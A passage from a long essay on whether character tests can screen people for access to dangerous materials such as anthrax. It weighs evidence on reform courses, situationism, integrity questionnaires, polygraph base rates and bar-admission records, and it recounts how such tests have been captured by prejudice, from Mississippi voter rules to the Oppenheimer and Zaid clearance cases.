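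Somebody would also have to run the programme. Andersson argues that if people are too flawed to solve their problems, they are too flawed to design a cure for themselves. Owen Schaefer, one of his readers, sensibly replied that people may judge well most of the time and still fail catastrophically now and then, so they could use their good judgement to guard against the failures. But Sparrow most fears people who merely claim to be enhanced. Rulers already say that they alone can be trusted with power, and a bogus science of morals would let them claim to have proof.

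### What each can promise, and how applicants can fake it

Suppose, as a rough model, that whatever trait makes people misuse anthrax follows a bell curve, and that only the worst 1 person in 10,000 is bad enough to do so. If a course improved everyone by 0.19 standard deviations, the average effect in the largest prejudice studies, about 1 person in 22,000 would still be bad enough, so the risk would fall by slightly more than half. With Lowe's figure of 0.08, it would fall by about a quarter.

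Even halving a small risk could justify the cost of a course. But the calculation optimistically assumes that the worst person improves as much as everyone else. The most violent men in Liberia improved more than the others, but someone with a settled grudge may not improve at all, in which case the course would not reduce the danger.

Selection requires a test that can identify dangerous applicants, and it requires people's dispositions to be stable enough for the result to hold five years later. Evidence that people can be reformed slightly weakens the case for selection, because if six months of therapy can alter a person's traits, a divorce or a cruel supervisor might too.

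Applicants can fake good character under either approach. In selection, they can lie at the interview or give the answers an honest person would give on an integrity test, a questionnaire employers use to predict dishonesty at work. Faking reform takes longer, but the course itself teaches people what to say. Lowe worries that participants in experiments adjust their answers to please researchers, even though they have little to gain. Applicants have more reason to do so, because their careers may depend on their answers. Another of Andersson's readers imagined people taking a moral treatment just for the certificate, because employers preferred staff who had one. That would not matter if the treatment worked on everybody, but a course may work only on people who want to change.

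Requiring applicants to finish a course could even raise the share of dangerous people among those admitted. About two-thirds of the Liberian men assigned to therapy attended most of the sessions. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to the laboratory, one of them is dangerous, and two-thirds of the harmless applicants finish a long course. The dangerous applicant wants access badly enough to finish it too. Unless the course changes her, the share of dangerous people rises from 1 in 10,000 applicants to about 1 in 6,700 of those who finish.

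The director should therefore select people first, and should not admit anyone just because they have a certificate of reform. She can still offer therapy and training to those she admits, many of whom would benefit. The counsellor should not tell her what people say in sessions unless someone's life is in danger, because staff who expect their words to be reported will keep their anger to themselves.

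Reform is better evidence of good character if it happened before anyone offered a reward for it. Ines, the former burglar, has lived honestly for twenty years, and for most of that time she presumably had no thought of working with anthrax. She could have faked eight weeks of good answers, but very few people would keep up a pretence for twenty years in case a laboratory later asked about their character.

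## Measure character and count the errors

Ines's twenty years of honesty can help the director predict how she will behave alone with anthrax only if honesty carries over from one part of life to another. Psychologists have been testing this for about a century. Honesty does carry over a little, but not enough for a gatekeeper to judge an applicant from a few observations.

### Whether there is anything stable to measure

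In the 1920s the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when the children thought nobody would know. A child might copy from an answer key, overstate how many pull-ups he had done, or pocket coins from a puzzle. *Studies in the Nature of Character* (Hartshorne, May and colleagues, 1928) reports how far children who cheated in one test also cheated in others. It uses correlations, which measure how closely two results go together on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other.

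The average correlation between cheating in one kind of test and cheating in another was only about 0.23. But the correlation between copying from an answer key in March and copying from one in October was nearly 0.8. So a man who cheats at cards is probably only a little more likely than other people to fake inventory records, while a man who faked inventory records in his last job is much more likely to do it again.

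A long record is a fair guide to how honest somebody usually is, but a weaker guide to what they will do on a single occasion. If single tests of honesty correlate at 0.23, a child's total over ten different tests should correlate at about 0.75 with the total over ten others, but at only about 0.42 with what the child does on one further occasion. This limits how far a good record can justify access to anthrax, because misusing it once is enough to cause serious harm.

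In the late 1990s the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments on adults to argue that most people lack virtues and vices altogether. Their position is called situationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. If most people had virtues such as compassion, experiments would show most of them acting compassionately in many different situations.
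2. Experiments show instead that trivial changes in the situation greatly alter what people do.
3. So most people do not have these virtues.

They made the same argument against vices. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) begins with people leaving a phone booth just as a stranger drops a folder of papers. Of the 16 callers who had found a coin in the booth, 14 helped, but only one of the 25 who had found nothing did. In another experiment, people heard a crash in the next room and then a woman's scream. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise.

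Doris accepts that people differ, but he thinks their traits are narrow, or "local", so someone may be reliably honest in one kind of situation and reliably dishonest in another. Metapsychology's *Lack of Character*, a review of his later book, gives as examples honesty about returning excess change and honesty on tax returns.

Some of this evidence is weak. Researchers have had trouble repeating the coin experiment, and people may behave differently in real emergencies. When Philpot and colleagues watched 219 street-camera recordings of aggression in three countries, at least one bystander stepped in about 91% of the time. But the average incident had 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four did anything. Defenders of Aristotle reply that he always thought virtue was rare. His ethics may be consistent with the evidence in that case, but a rule that really required virtue would exclude nearly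 everybody.

The philosopher Christian Miller agrees that most people have neither virtues nor vices, but he thinks they do have broad "mixed" traits. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Character and Moral Psychology*, a mixed trait does not reliably lead to good or to bad behaviour in every situation. A technician might admit mistakes in private but hide them when they would embarrass her in front of colleagues. If Miller is right, the director should ask which situations lead an applicant to behave badly, since labels like "honest" and "dishonest" leave that out. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* notes that his theory, like situationism, gives some reason to distrust everyday judgements of character.

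A few people may still be consistent. *How often do you cheat?* describes an experiment in which some participants were honest in every task and others dishonest in every one. A questionnaire meant to measure honesty and humility did not distinguish honest participants from dishonest ones.

### Integrity questionnaires

The integrity tests that employers use are questionnaires of the same sort. Some include direct questions about whether the applicant has ever stolen from an employer, or how severely a firm should punish a thief. Others cover traits such as dependability.

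Psychologists judge these tests by their validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and some later measure of their conduct. Suppose an employer hires the better-scoring half of the applicants, and scores and conduct both follow a bell curve. With a coefficient of 0, half of those hired will behave better than the average applicant, the same share as if the employer had chosen at random. With a coefficient of 0.15 the share is 55%, and with 0.41 it is 63%.

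The two main reviews differ on how well integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 coefficients and estimated a validity of 0.41. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies and estimated 0.15.

Much of the difference seems to come from which studies each review counted. Van Iddekinge and colleagues accepted only studies that met professional standards and concerned the conduct of individuals. They said in a reply to critics, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain would have qualified. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012),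 Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran objected that the new review used a partial database and included scales that were not integrity tests. The reviews also adjusted their figures differently. Both raised the raw correlations to allow for unreliable supervisor ratings, but the 1993 review raised them further because employers can observe only the people they hire.

The results also differ by who did the research. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average validity of 0.27 for job performance in studies by the tests' publishers, and 0.12 in studies by others. Publishers have an obvious reason to withhold disappointing results. But Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) correctly pointed out in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* that even Van Iddekinge's sceptical review found a meaningful link between the tests and misconduct at work.

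The strength of that link depends on how researchers measure misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues put the validity at 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used company records, and 0.11 when other people did the reporting. The high figure probably partly reflects candour, since employees who admit theft on the test will also admit it in the survey, and those who lie on the test will lie again. But records miss undiscovered thefts, so the low figures may be too low.

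What people say about themselves can be a poor guide to what they do. *What Deters Crime?* found a correlation of 0.08 between people's estimates of how likely they were to commit various crimes and how much they seemed to cheat in a dice game for money.

A supermarket that hires a thousand cashiers could still find a test with a validity of 0.15 worth buying, since slightly fewer thefts per cashier would add up. A laboratory is trying to prevent a single terrible act. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report by the same team as the 1993 review, found that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone. Nobody knows how well they predict the theft of anthrax, because there have been far too few cases to measure it.

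### Interviews and references

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people told lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Yet interviewers often believe they can tell when someone is lying. Interviews are more useful for collecting facts that somebody can check afterwards. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) describes research on American police officers in which gaps and contradictions in applicants' accounts of their past helped to distinguish those whom their departments later disciplined.

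Applicants choose who writes their references, so reports from people who had to supervise them are more informative. Levin describes a study that compared 235 doctors disciplined by medical boards with other graduates of the same schools. Complaints of unprofessional behaviour in supervisors' reports from medical school were strongly associated with later discipline. In a study of hospital trainees, those rated poorly for professionalism were nearly twice as likely as their colleagues to be disciplined later, but most never were.

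### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. No bodily response is unique to lying, and an honest person may react because she fears the examiner won't believe her. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies and concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, did much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Screening is harder because the examiner has no incident to ask about and must ask vague questions about a whole career.

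In its example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees, the committee assumed an accuracy of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time. This was generous, because the median accuracy in 52 sets of laboratory results was 0.86, and the committee thought real screening was less accurate than laboratory tests.

At the sensitive setting 1,606 people fail, of whom 8 are spies, so the test fails about 200 innocent people for each spy it catches. At the lenient setting it fails about 20 innocent people for each spy it catches, but it catches only 2 spies. The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5% of the 10,000 employees correctly, but passing all of them without any test would classify 99.9% correctly.

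A formula shows how much the rarity of spies matters. Let b be the base rate, s the share of spies who fail the test, and f the share of innocent people who fail it. The share of those failing who are really spies is then:

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

At the sensitive setting, s is 80% and f is 16%. The table keeps the test the same and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate of spies | Share of those failing who are spies | Innocent people failing for each spy |
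|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 |

Such a test might help a detective with two suspects, one of them guilty. But if a director used it to screen applicants, and 1 in 10,000 was dangerous, nearly everyone who failed would be harmless. If half the applicants it failed were to be dangerous, it could fail only about 1 in 12,500 of the harmless ones.

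The test still has some value. Turning away 1,606 employees at random would remove 1.6 spies on average, while the test removes 8. Whether that is worth the injustice depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. In an earlier example, we assumed that 1 applicant in 10,000 would misuse a germ and kill 5,000 people, so each admission would cause half a death on average. If the test worked as well on these applicants, admitting someone who failed would lead to about 2.5 deaths on average, and admitting someone who passed to about 0.12. A researcher whose work is likely to save one life should then be admitted only after passing, while one whose work is likely to save ten should be admitted either way.

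This defence of the test depends on dangerous people failing it as often as they do in the example. The National Research Council warned that such people might learn to control their responses, and that serious spies had the strongest reasons to try. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to the Soviet Union. If every spy could do the same, the agency would lose 1,598 loyal employees by using the sensitive test and catch no spies.

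### The Connecticut lawyers

Records of past conduct are harder to fake than bodily responses, and American lawyers must disclose theirs before they can practise. State examiners ask about matters such as convictions, debts, traffic offences and mental health, on the theory that past trouble predicts future misconduct. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman tested this theory in Connecticut in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015). They compared the lawyers admitted there from 1989 to 1992 who had been disciplined by 2009 with a random sample of the rest, for a total of 1,343 lawyers.

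Several answers were associated with later discipline. Among disciplined lawyers, 23.8% had reported overdue credit accounts, compared with 7.2% of the others. For criminal convictions the shares were 5.6% and 2.1%. The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed the risk when the other factors stayed the same:

| Factor | Change in the chance of discipline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
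| Overdue credit accounts | +2.7 |
| Being male | +2.5 |
| Past mental health diagnosis or treatment | +2.2 (weak evidence, and only for milder discipline) |
| Law school ranked in the top half | −1.7 |
| A criminal conviction | +1.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Each traffic violation | +0.4 |
| Each $1,000 of student debt | +0.04 |

The researchers built a statistical model from everything in the files and treated it as predicting discipline when it gave a lawyer more than a 50% chance of being disciplined. The model was right about all 1,198 lawyers with clean records, but it identified only 2 of the 145 disciplined lawyers whose files the researchers could find.

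A threshold of 50% is demanding, and a lower one would have caught more. But the low base rate is a problem here, as it is with spies, since only about 2.4% of the lawyers ever faced discipline. Among 10,000 such lawyers, a rule against overdue accounts would exclude about 57 of the 240 who would later face discipline, along with about 700 who would not. According to LSAC's *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, even a factor that doubles the risk leaves it at only about 5%, and few regulators would refuse a lawyer for that. A laboratory director might well refuse someone with a 5% chance of releasing anthrax, because the harm would be much greater.

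It is also unclear whether the factors have much to do with character. Graduates of lower-ranked schools more often work alone or in small firms, where they may have no secretary to return calls, and the authorities discipline lawyers in these practices more often. Debt may partly reflect a poor family, which raises a question about class prejudice, discussed in the next section.

The files were also incomplete. Nobody in the sample had reported cheating at university, yet in a 2006 survey 45% of law students admitted to cheating in the previous year. Fuller records might predict better, but Levin doubts they would predict well enough to justify refusing anyone. Experienced examiners probably wouldn't do better than the model either. A 1996 review by Grove and Meehl, which Levin cites, found that formulas almost always predict at least as well as experts' impressions.

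Other studies of lawyers are less discouraging but also less reliable. In Minnesota, applicants who disclosed past problems were four times as likely to commit misconduct later, but the study covered only 52 disciplined lawyers, and one of the researchers later said it was not scientific. Florida admits some applicants on conditions, mostly because of addiction or mental illness. The authorities later disciplined 10 of 44 lawyers admitted this way in 1998 and 1999. But they were watching these lawyers unusually closely, and punished some for missing a drug test rather than harming a client.

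### What a gatekeeper can do with the results

Past misconduct can justify exclusion if it is recent, proven and similar to the misuse the gatekeeper fears. Similarity matters because, as the children's cheating suggests, people repeat themselves most reliably in the same kind of situation. A microbiologist who falsified an inventory two years ago should not get a key. Ines's burglary does not meet this standard, because it happened twenty years ago and had nothing to do with laboratories. Even among young lawyers, a conviction barely changed the estimated risk.

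Sometimes a person's record is so clear that no character test is necessary. Illinois refused a law licence to Matthew Hale, a white supremacist who had devoted himself to inciting racial hatred. A court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for asking an FBI informant to kill a judge. Levin points out that nobody can know whether Hale would have acted differently if Illinois had admitted him, but the refusal looks wise.

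A weaker warning, such as a failed polygraph test or a poor integrity score, can justify a closer look at somebody. The National Research Council recommended that agencies treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for punishing or dismissing an employee. A doctor who gets a worrying result from a cheap test can usually order a better one, but the committee knew of no better test for spies. The agency would have to check documents and talk to former colleagues instead. At a week for each of the 1,606 people who failed, that would take one investigator 31 years. The gatekeeper should therefore decide how many cases she can investigate properly before she sets the passing score.

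A second test would probably repeat some of the first one's errors, because someone whose heart races at the first will probably be just as nervous at the second and fail again. If the two tests' errors were independent, only about 256 innocent employees would fail both, along with 6 of the 10 spies. The actual number of innocent employees failing both would probably be higher.

No instrument described here can certify that a person is virtuous. Passing the sensitive polygraph test would lower the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200, a real improvement but not enough to justify giving her unsupervised access to secrets. The National Research Council worried that officials who believed in the polygraph would relax their other precautions. A laboratory that stopped requiring two people at the freezer because everyone had passed would probably be less safe than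 one that kept the requirement and never tested anybody.

Ruth, who would poison her former colleague if she could get away with it, might do well on all of these measures. She has no criminal convictions, doesn't steal, and could describe her career without contradicting herself. Her malice is a very local trait, since it concerns one man. The director's best chance of discovering it is to call people who worked with both of them and ask how the two got on. Even then, the director would learn only that Ruth had quarrelled with somebody over credit for research, as many harmless scientists have.

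## Check the test for prejudice and class interest

When a referee tells the director that Ruth once quarrelled with a colleague over credit for research, the director has to interpret the quarrel. She might put it down to spite because Ruth is a woman, when she would have put it down to ambition in a man. A character test leaves room for judgement and therefore for prejudice, and some of the people who designed such tests intended this. Capture is the use of a test to serve the prejudices or interests of those who run it. It has happened many times in American history, in different ways.

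### Mississippi's voters

In 1960 Mississippi amended its constitution to require new voters to be of good moral character. The constitution did not define the phrase, and a county registrar, in practice always white, decided who met it. People already registered were exempt. They included most white adults but very few black adults, so the rule fell mainly on black applicants without mentioning race. A 1962 law required applicants' names to be printed in newspapers for two weeks and let any voter challenge an applicant's character.

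The federal government sued over the rule. In *United States v. State of Mississippi* (1964), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi set out the complaint and dismissed the case, but the U.S. Supreme Court sent it back for trial in *United States v. Mississippi* (1965). Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August, before the case was resolved. Section 4(c) listed good moral character with literacy tests as a "test or device". The Act suspended all such tests in places that had used one in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted, without requiring proof that a particular registrar was biased. Mississippi also amended its constitution to drop the rule. When the case came back, the District Court treated the Act and the amendments as having changed the dispute.

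The share of black adults in Mississippi who were registered to vote rose from about 7% in 1964 to about 60% in 1967. Federal officials and years of campaigning contributed to this rise, along with the suspension. An improvement in black Mississippians' moral character is unlikely to explain such a large change in three years.

Congress left in place the rules that deny the vote to people with felony convictions, which depend less on a registrar's opinion. But people can write their prejudices into a list of crimes too. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 took the vote from anyone convicted of burglary, theft, arson or bigamy, among other crimes, but not from murderers or rapists. Ines would have lost her vote under that list because of her burglary at nineteen. The state's supreme court said in 1896 that the drafters had picked offences they thought black people were more likely to commit.

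### Lawyers choosing lawyers

Lawyers who judge applicants to their own profession have a commercial motive to be strict, because each refusal removes a competitor. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode studied American bar admission in 1985 and found that examiners formally refused well under 1% of applicants on grounds of character. Their standards varied widely. One local committee in Michigan declined to certify a man who had broken a fishing-licence law ten years before, while at about the same time other examiners in the state admitted people convicted of child molesting and of conspiring to bomb a public building. Rhode also found that the profession was stricter with applicants than with licensed lawyers, as one would expect if the test protected lawyers more than their clients.

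Earlier examiners had used the test more openly. In 1928, when leaders of the bar were complaining about the sons of Jewish immigrants, Pennsylvania began requiring prospective law students to find a lawyer to sponsor them and to attend a character interview. Applicants whose families knew lawyers socially could easily find a sponsor.

Illinois refused Myra Bradwell a law license in 1869 because she was a woman, although she had passed the bar examination. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1873, one justice argued that women's natural timidity and delicacy made them unfit for many occupations. He used a claim about character to defend a condition based on status, and nobody had checked that claim against Bradwell herself, who ran a successful legal newspaper.

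Political dissenters had similar trouble. George Anastaplo, a war veteran who passed the Illinois bar examination in 1950, told his examiners that people have a right to overthrow a tyrannical government, a view he took from the Declaration of Independence. When they asked whether he was a Communist, he refused on principle to answer. Illinois never admitted him, though nobody produced evidence that he had done anything dishonest. The state later used the same power to keep out Matthew Hale, the violent white supremacist.

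Questions that look neutral can introduce class prejudice. Taken at face value, the estimates from the study of Connecticut lawyers imply that $50,000 of student debt adds two percentage points to the chance of later discipline, nearly twice as much as a criminal conviction does. An examiner who followed these figures would prefer a convict whose rich parents paid his tuition to an honest student who had to borrow. It would be fairer to judge an applicant on what she has done, by asking whether she hid her debts or refused to pay them when she could.

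### A risk that the rule created

President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450, of April 1953, listed "sexual perversion" among the facts that could make someone a security risk in a government job. Officials took it to cover gay men and lesbians, and thousands lost their posts. The official argument ran like this:

1. An enemy can blackmail anybody who has a ruinous secret.
2. Gay employees have a ruinous secret.
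3. So gay employees are a security risk.

The second step was true largely because the government dismissed any employee whose secret came out. A married man with a mistress also had something to hide, but investigators did not search for adulterers as hard.

The evidence that gay people were a greater security risk was poor from the start. In 1950 a Senate committee relied on the example of Alfred Redl, an Austrian officer before the First World War, who seems to have sold secrets mainly for money. A Navy board reported in 1957 that it had found no data to support the belief, and the Navy kept the report secret for about twenty years. Also in 1957, the Army Map Service dismissed the astronomer Frank Kameny for being gay. A 1991 review for the Defense Department counted 117 Americans who had spied since 1945. Six were gay, and their motives appeared to be the usual ones, money and resentment.

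The civil service dropped its general bar on gay employees in 1975. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, stopped agencies from refusing a security clearance because of sexual orientation. If a gatekeeper wants staff who can't be coerced, as the biosecurity board NSABB did, she should check whether her own rules expose them to blackmail. For example, a blackmailer can threaten to report staff for seeing a psychiatrist if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

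### Oppenheimer and Qian

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Many of his friends and relatives had been Communists, and in 1943 he told army security officers a false story about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. The Atomic Energy Commission knew most of this when it cleared him in 1947. Two years later he advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. This made him enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became the Commission's chairman.

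In June 1954 the Commission voted four to one against renewing Oppenheimer's clearance, citing "fundamental defects" in his character. The panel that heard the evidence had also voted two to one against him, though it thought him loyal and discreet with secrets. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the documents the panel had read. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

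He had lied to security officers, as his accusers said, and a gatekeeper may fairly hold that against someone. But the lie was eleven years old by then, and officials had considered it when they cleared him in 1947. The largest change since then was that he had given unwelcome advice.

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born engineer who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950. The government alleged that he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied. When he decided to leave for China, officials kept him in the country for five years because of what he knew. In 1955 they let him go as part of negotiations over American prisoners, and he went on to lead the development of China's missiles. Dan Kimball, a former navy secretary who had known him, called the affair the stupidest thing the United States ever did.

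Qian had family in China and might have gone home anyway, but he had applied for American citizenship the year before he lost his clearance. Wrongly rejecting someone who already has dangerous knowledge loses his work and may also send that knowledge to a rival who would welcome him. Any rule that turns people away by nationality or association has this drawback, including the nationality rules for AI models discussed later.

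### Punishing a lawyer for his clients

Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers and intelligence officers, had held a security clearance for over two decades. One client was the official whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump declared in a memorandum that access to secrets for Zaid and 14 others was "no longer in the national interest". Agencies cancelled Zaid's clearance without assessing him. One agency refused to let him see a complaint he had helped a client file.

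Executive Order 12968 sets the official standard for access, which calls for a history that shows loyalty, "strength of character, trustworthiness, honesty, reliability, discretion, and sound judgment", but nobody applied that standard to Zaid. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), found on the evidence so far that his work for clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the decision to revoke his clearance, and it blocked the memorandum as it applied to him. The Justice Department appealed, arguing that the constitution leaves decisions about secrets to the executive branch and that judges may not second-guess them, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on 14 May 2026, and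 the Knight Institute's page on *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) lists it as awaiting a decision.

Zaid was one of many. Axios's *Judge blocks Trump effort to yank whistleblower attorney's security clearance* (2025) mentions restrictions on law firms and on 51 former officials who had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. The Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore* (2026) reports that Trump revoked 37 more clearances in August 2025. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall lost his in August 2026 after the administration accused him of disclosing sensitive information about the president's new aircraft. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified. Unlike a list of clients, that accusation concerns misuse of secrets, so it deserves a hearing before somebody neutral.

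### Comparing admission rates

These cases came to light because the victims were famous or the officials were careless about hiding their motives. Bias against ordinary applicants shows up mainly in statistics, and for American security clearances the statistics were missing. *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2022), a study of possible bias against black Americans for the research institute RAND, found that no stage of the clearance process recorded applicants' race. Employers did record it when hiring, but the study did not link those records to clearance decisions. It could therefore identify only where bias might enter, such as through questions about money, drugs and arrests, or through investigators who prefer people like themselves.

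Suppose a laboratory does keep such records. It has admitted 800 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 110 of 200 from another, which is 80% against 55%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives:

0.55 / 0.80 ≈ 0.69

American employment regulators have a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, may indicate discrimination. The laboratory would have had to admit 128 people from the second group to reach that ratio, and 160 to match the first group's rate. With numbers this large, chance is not a plausible explanation. If the laboratory had admitted 8 of 10 people from the first group and 11 of 20 from the second, the ratio would be the same, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that unusual about one time in four.

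A low ratio is a reason to look for an explanation, and the explanation may be innocent. Suppose the laboratory admits 90% of experienced applicants and 40% of novices, whichever group they belong to:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced applicants admitted | 720 of 800 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Novices admitted | 80 of 200 (40%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All applicants admitted | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

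The whole gap now comes from a difference in experience. The reviewer should then ask whether experience makes people safer, and whether the second group lacks it because other laboratories refused to train them. Equal rates can also mislead, since an 80% rate for both groups could conceal much prejudice if the second group's applicants were much better qualified.

If prejudice did explain the gap, 50 people would have lost their places for almost no gain in safety. If 1 person in 10,000 is dangerous, a group of 50 would include a dangerous person at only about one laboratory in 200, but all 200 would lose researchers who posed no danger.

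The four-fifths rule is nearly useless where almost everybody passes. If a gatekeeper refuses 0.5% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.95, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8, although she refuses the second group ten times as often. The American programme for dangerous germs had rejected only 0.6% of applications, so a reviewer there would have to compare refusal rates instead.

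*An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON's Personnel Security* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) did join the two kinds of record, for 976,858 people who worked for or with the US Navy between 2017 and 2019. Among those whose cases came up for a decision, officials denied or revoked the clearances of 0.52% of black people and 0.55% of white people. The rate was between 0.5% and 0.6% in every racial group, and the same for men and women. The researchers suggest that standardised and mostly blind procedures may explain this. Their explanation fits other research they cite, in which supervisors' subjective ratings accounted for much of the slower promotion of women and minorities in the Navy.

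The result is reassuring, but the study has gaps. Lo and colleagues did not measure how long people waited, and an applicant may give up after two years and take another job. They also left out people whose race was unknown, about 11% of the total. The lack of differences is itself surprising. Even trivial differences usually show up among hundreds of thousands of people, yet age and type of employment hardly mattered either, and the statistical models explained almost none of the variation. Errors in matching the records could produce the same pattern, so somebody should repeat the study. Later that year, Beaghley, Paige and colleagues (2023) reported in another RAND study, *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce*, that the clearance process still did not collect or analyse demographic data.

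### Other checks a reviewer can run

Admission rates need many applicants, and a single laboratory may have only forty a year. Several other checks work with small numbers:

- **Change one detail.** Take real files, alter only the name, sex or nationality, and see whether assessors decide differently.
- **Use two assessors.** Give both the same files and keep them apart. If they often disagree, as the examiners in Michigan probably would have, the result depends too much on who reads the file.
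- **Test the insiders.** Apply the rule to people who already have access. If half the senior staff would fail, either the rule is too strict or the staff are unsafe.
- **Ask what is new.** When a gatekeeper refuses someone whom she or a predecessor once approved, list the facts that have come to light since. In Oppenheimer's case the list would have been short.
- **Follow those admitted.** If one group has to clear a higher bar, its members will probably have fewer lapses afterwards. Spilt cultures and late log entries are common enough to compare, though misuse is not.

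The last comparison can mislead if the groups already differed, so it works best on people who barely passed. Reviewers can also try the rule on imaginary applicants, such as the learned woman Maimonides would have turned away.

### Four safeguards

Written criteria are the easiest protection to adopt. In a 1957 bar admission case, the U.S. Supreme Court complained that "good moral character" was "unusually ambiguous", and a registrar or examiner can hide almost any motive behind such a phrase. But written criteria can still discriminate, as Executive Order 10450 and Mississippi's list of crimes did, so they also have to name conduct that evidence connects to the misuse in question. "Has falsified a laboratory record in the past five years" meets that standard, unlike "is of unsound morals".

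Giving reasons for a refusal lets people correct mistakes. If the director tells Ines that she has failed because of three burglaries, Ines can reply that another woman with the same name committed two of them. But a dishonest applicant may also learn from the reasons what to hide next time, or work out which colleague gave a warning. The director can reduce these risks by stating the substance of the complaint and withholding the source, provided somebody independent sees the whole file.

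That person matters most when the gatekeeper has a motive of her own. American law gives clearance applicants only limited outside help. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an outside body without expertise could not sensibly review a prediction about whether someone would betray secrets. Lower courts still will not review the prediction, but they sometimes review the method used to reach it. Zaid won his injunction because he had received no assessment at all. A refusal for the same reason after a token assessment would be much harder to challenge. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that the administration left open the possibility of agencies trying again to revoke his clearance. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) describes a man who said that his clearance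 had stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination, and who lost because of *Egan*.

The Court had a point about expertise, since a judge may know little about espionage or anthrax. But an independent reviewer can also be an expert. Three scientists from other laboratories, with access of their own and no stake in the result, could hear Tomas's appeal or Ines's. The director can suspend a suspect's access at once, and the panel can decide within a fortnight whether she was right.

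Outsiders can use published refusal rates to find patterns that no single applicant could see. Collecting the data is risky, because an assessor who knows an applicant's race may be influenced by it. Beaghley and colleagues suggest a voluntary survey, separate from the investigation, for independent researchers to analyse. Small laboratories would have to pool their figures, partly so that readers could not identify the only person refused. The figures also have to be accurate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has found that agencies' data on how long clearances take are too unreliable for proper oversight.

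A gatekeeper can defeat any of these safeguards if it is used alone. She can write fair criteria and ignore them, or give false reasons. She would find it harder to defend them to a panel that has the file when published figures also show that she refuses one group three times as often as another.

### When abuse counts against the principle

Defenders of character tests can accept all these cases and keep their principle. Police corruption does not show that theft should be legal. Similarly, a registrar's lies about who had good character do not show that character makes no difference to how people use power, and Ruth would be dangerous even if every past character test had been a fraud.

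The reply is sound as a defence of the principle, but a gatekeeper has to adopt a rule that particular people will apply. Abuse counts against the rule itself when the test cannot work without the discretion that allowed the abuse. If the director can state her criteria, other people can check her decisions and remove the prejudice, but if she can say only that she knows a good person when she meets one, nobody can tell her judgement from her dislikes. Abuse is also decisive when the honest part of a test does no better than a lottery for the same number of places, because the test then adds only prejudice.

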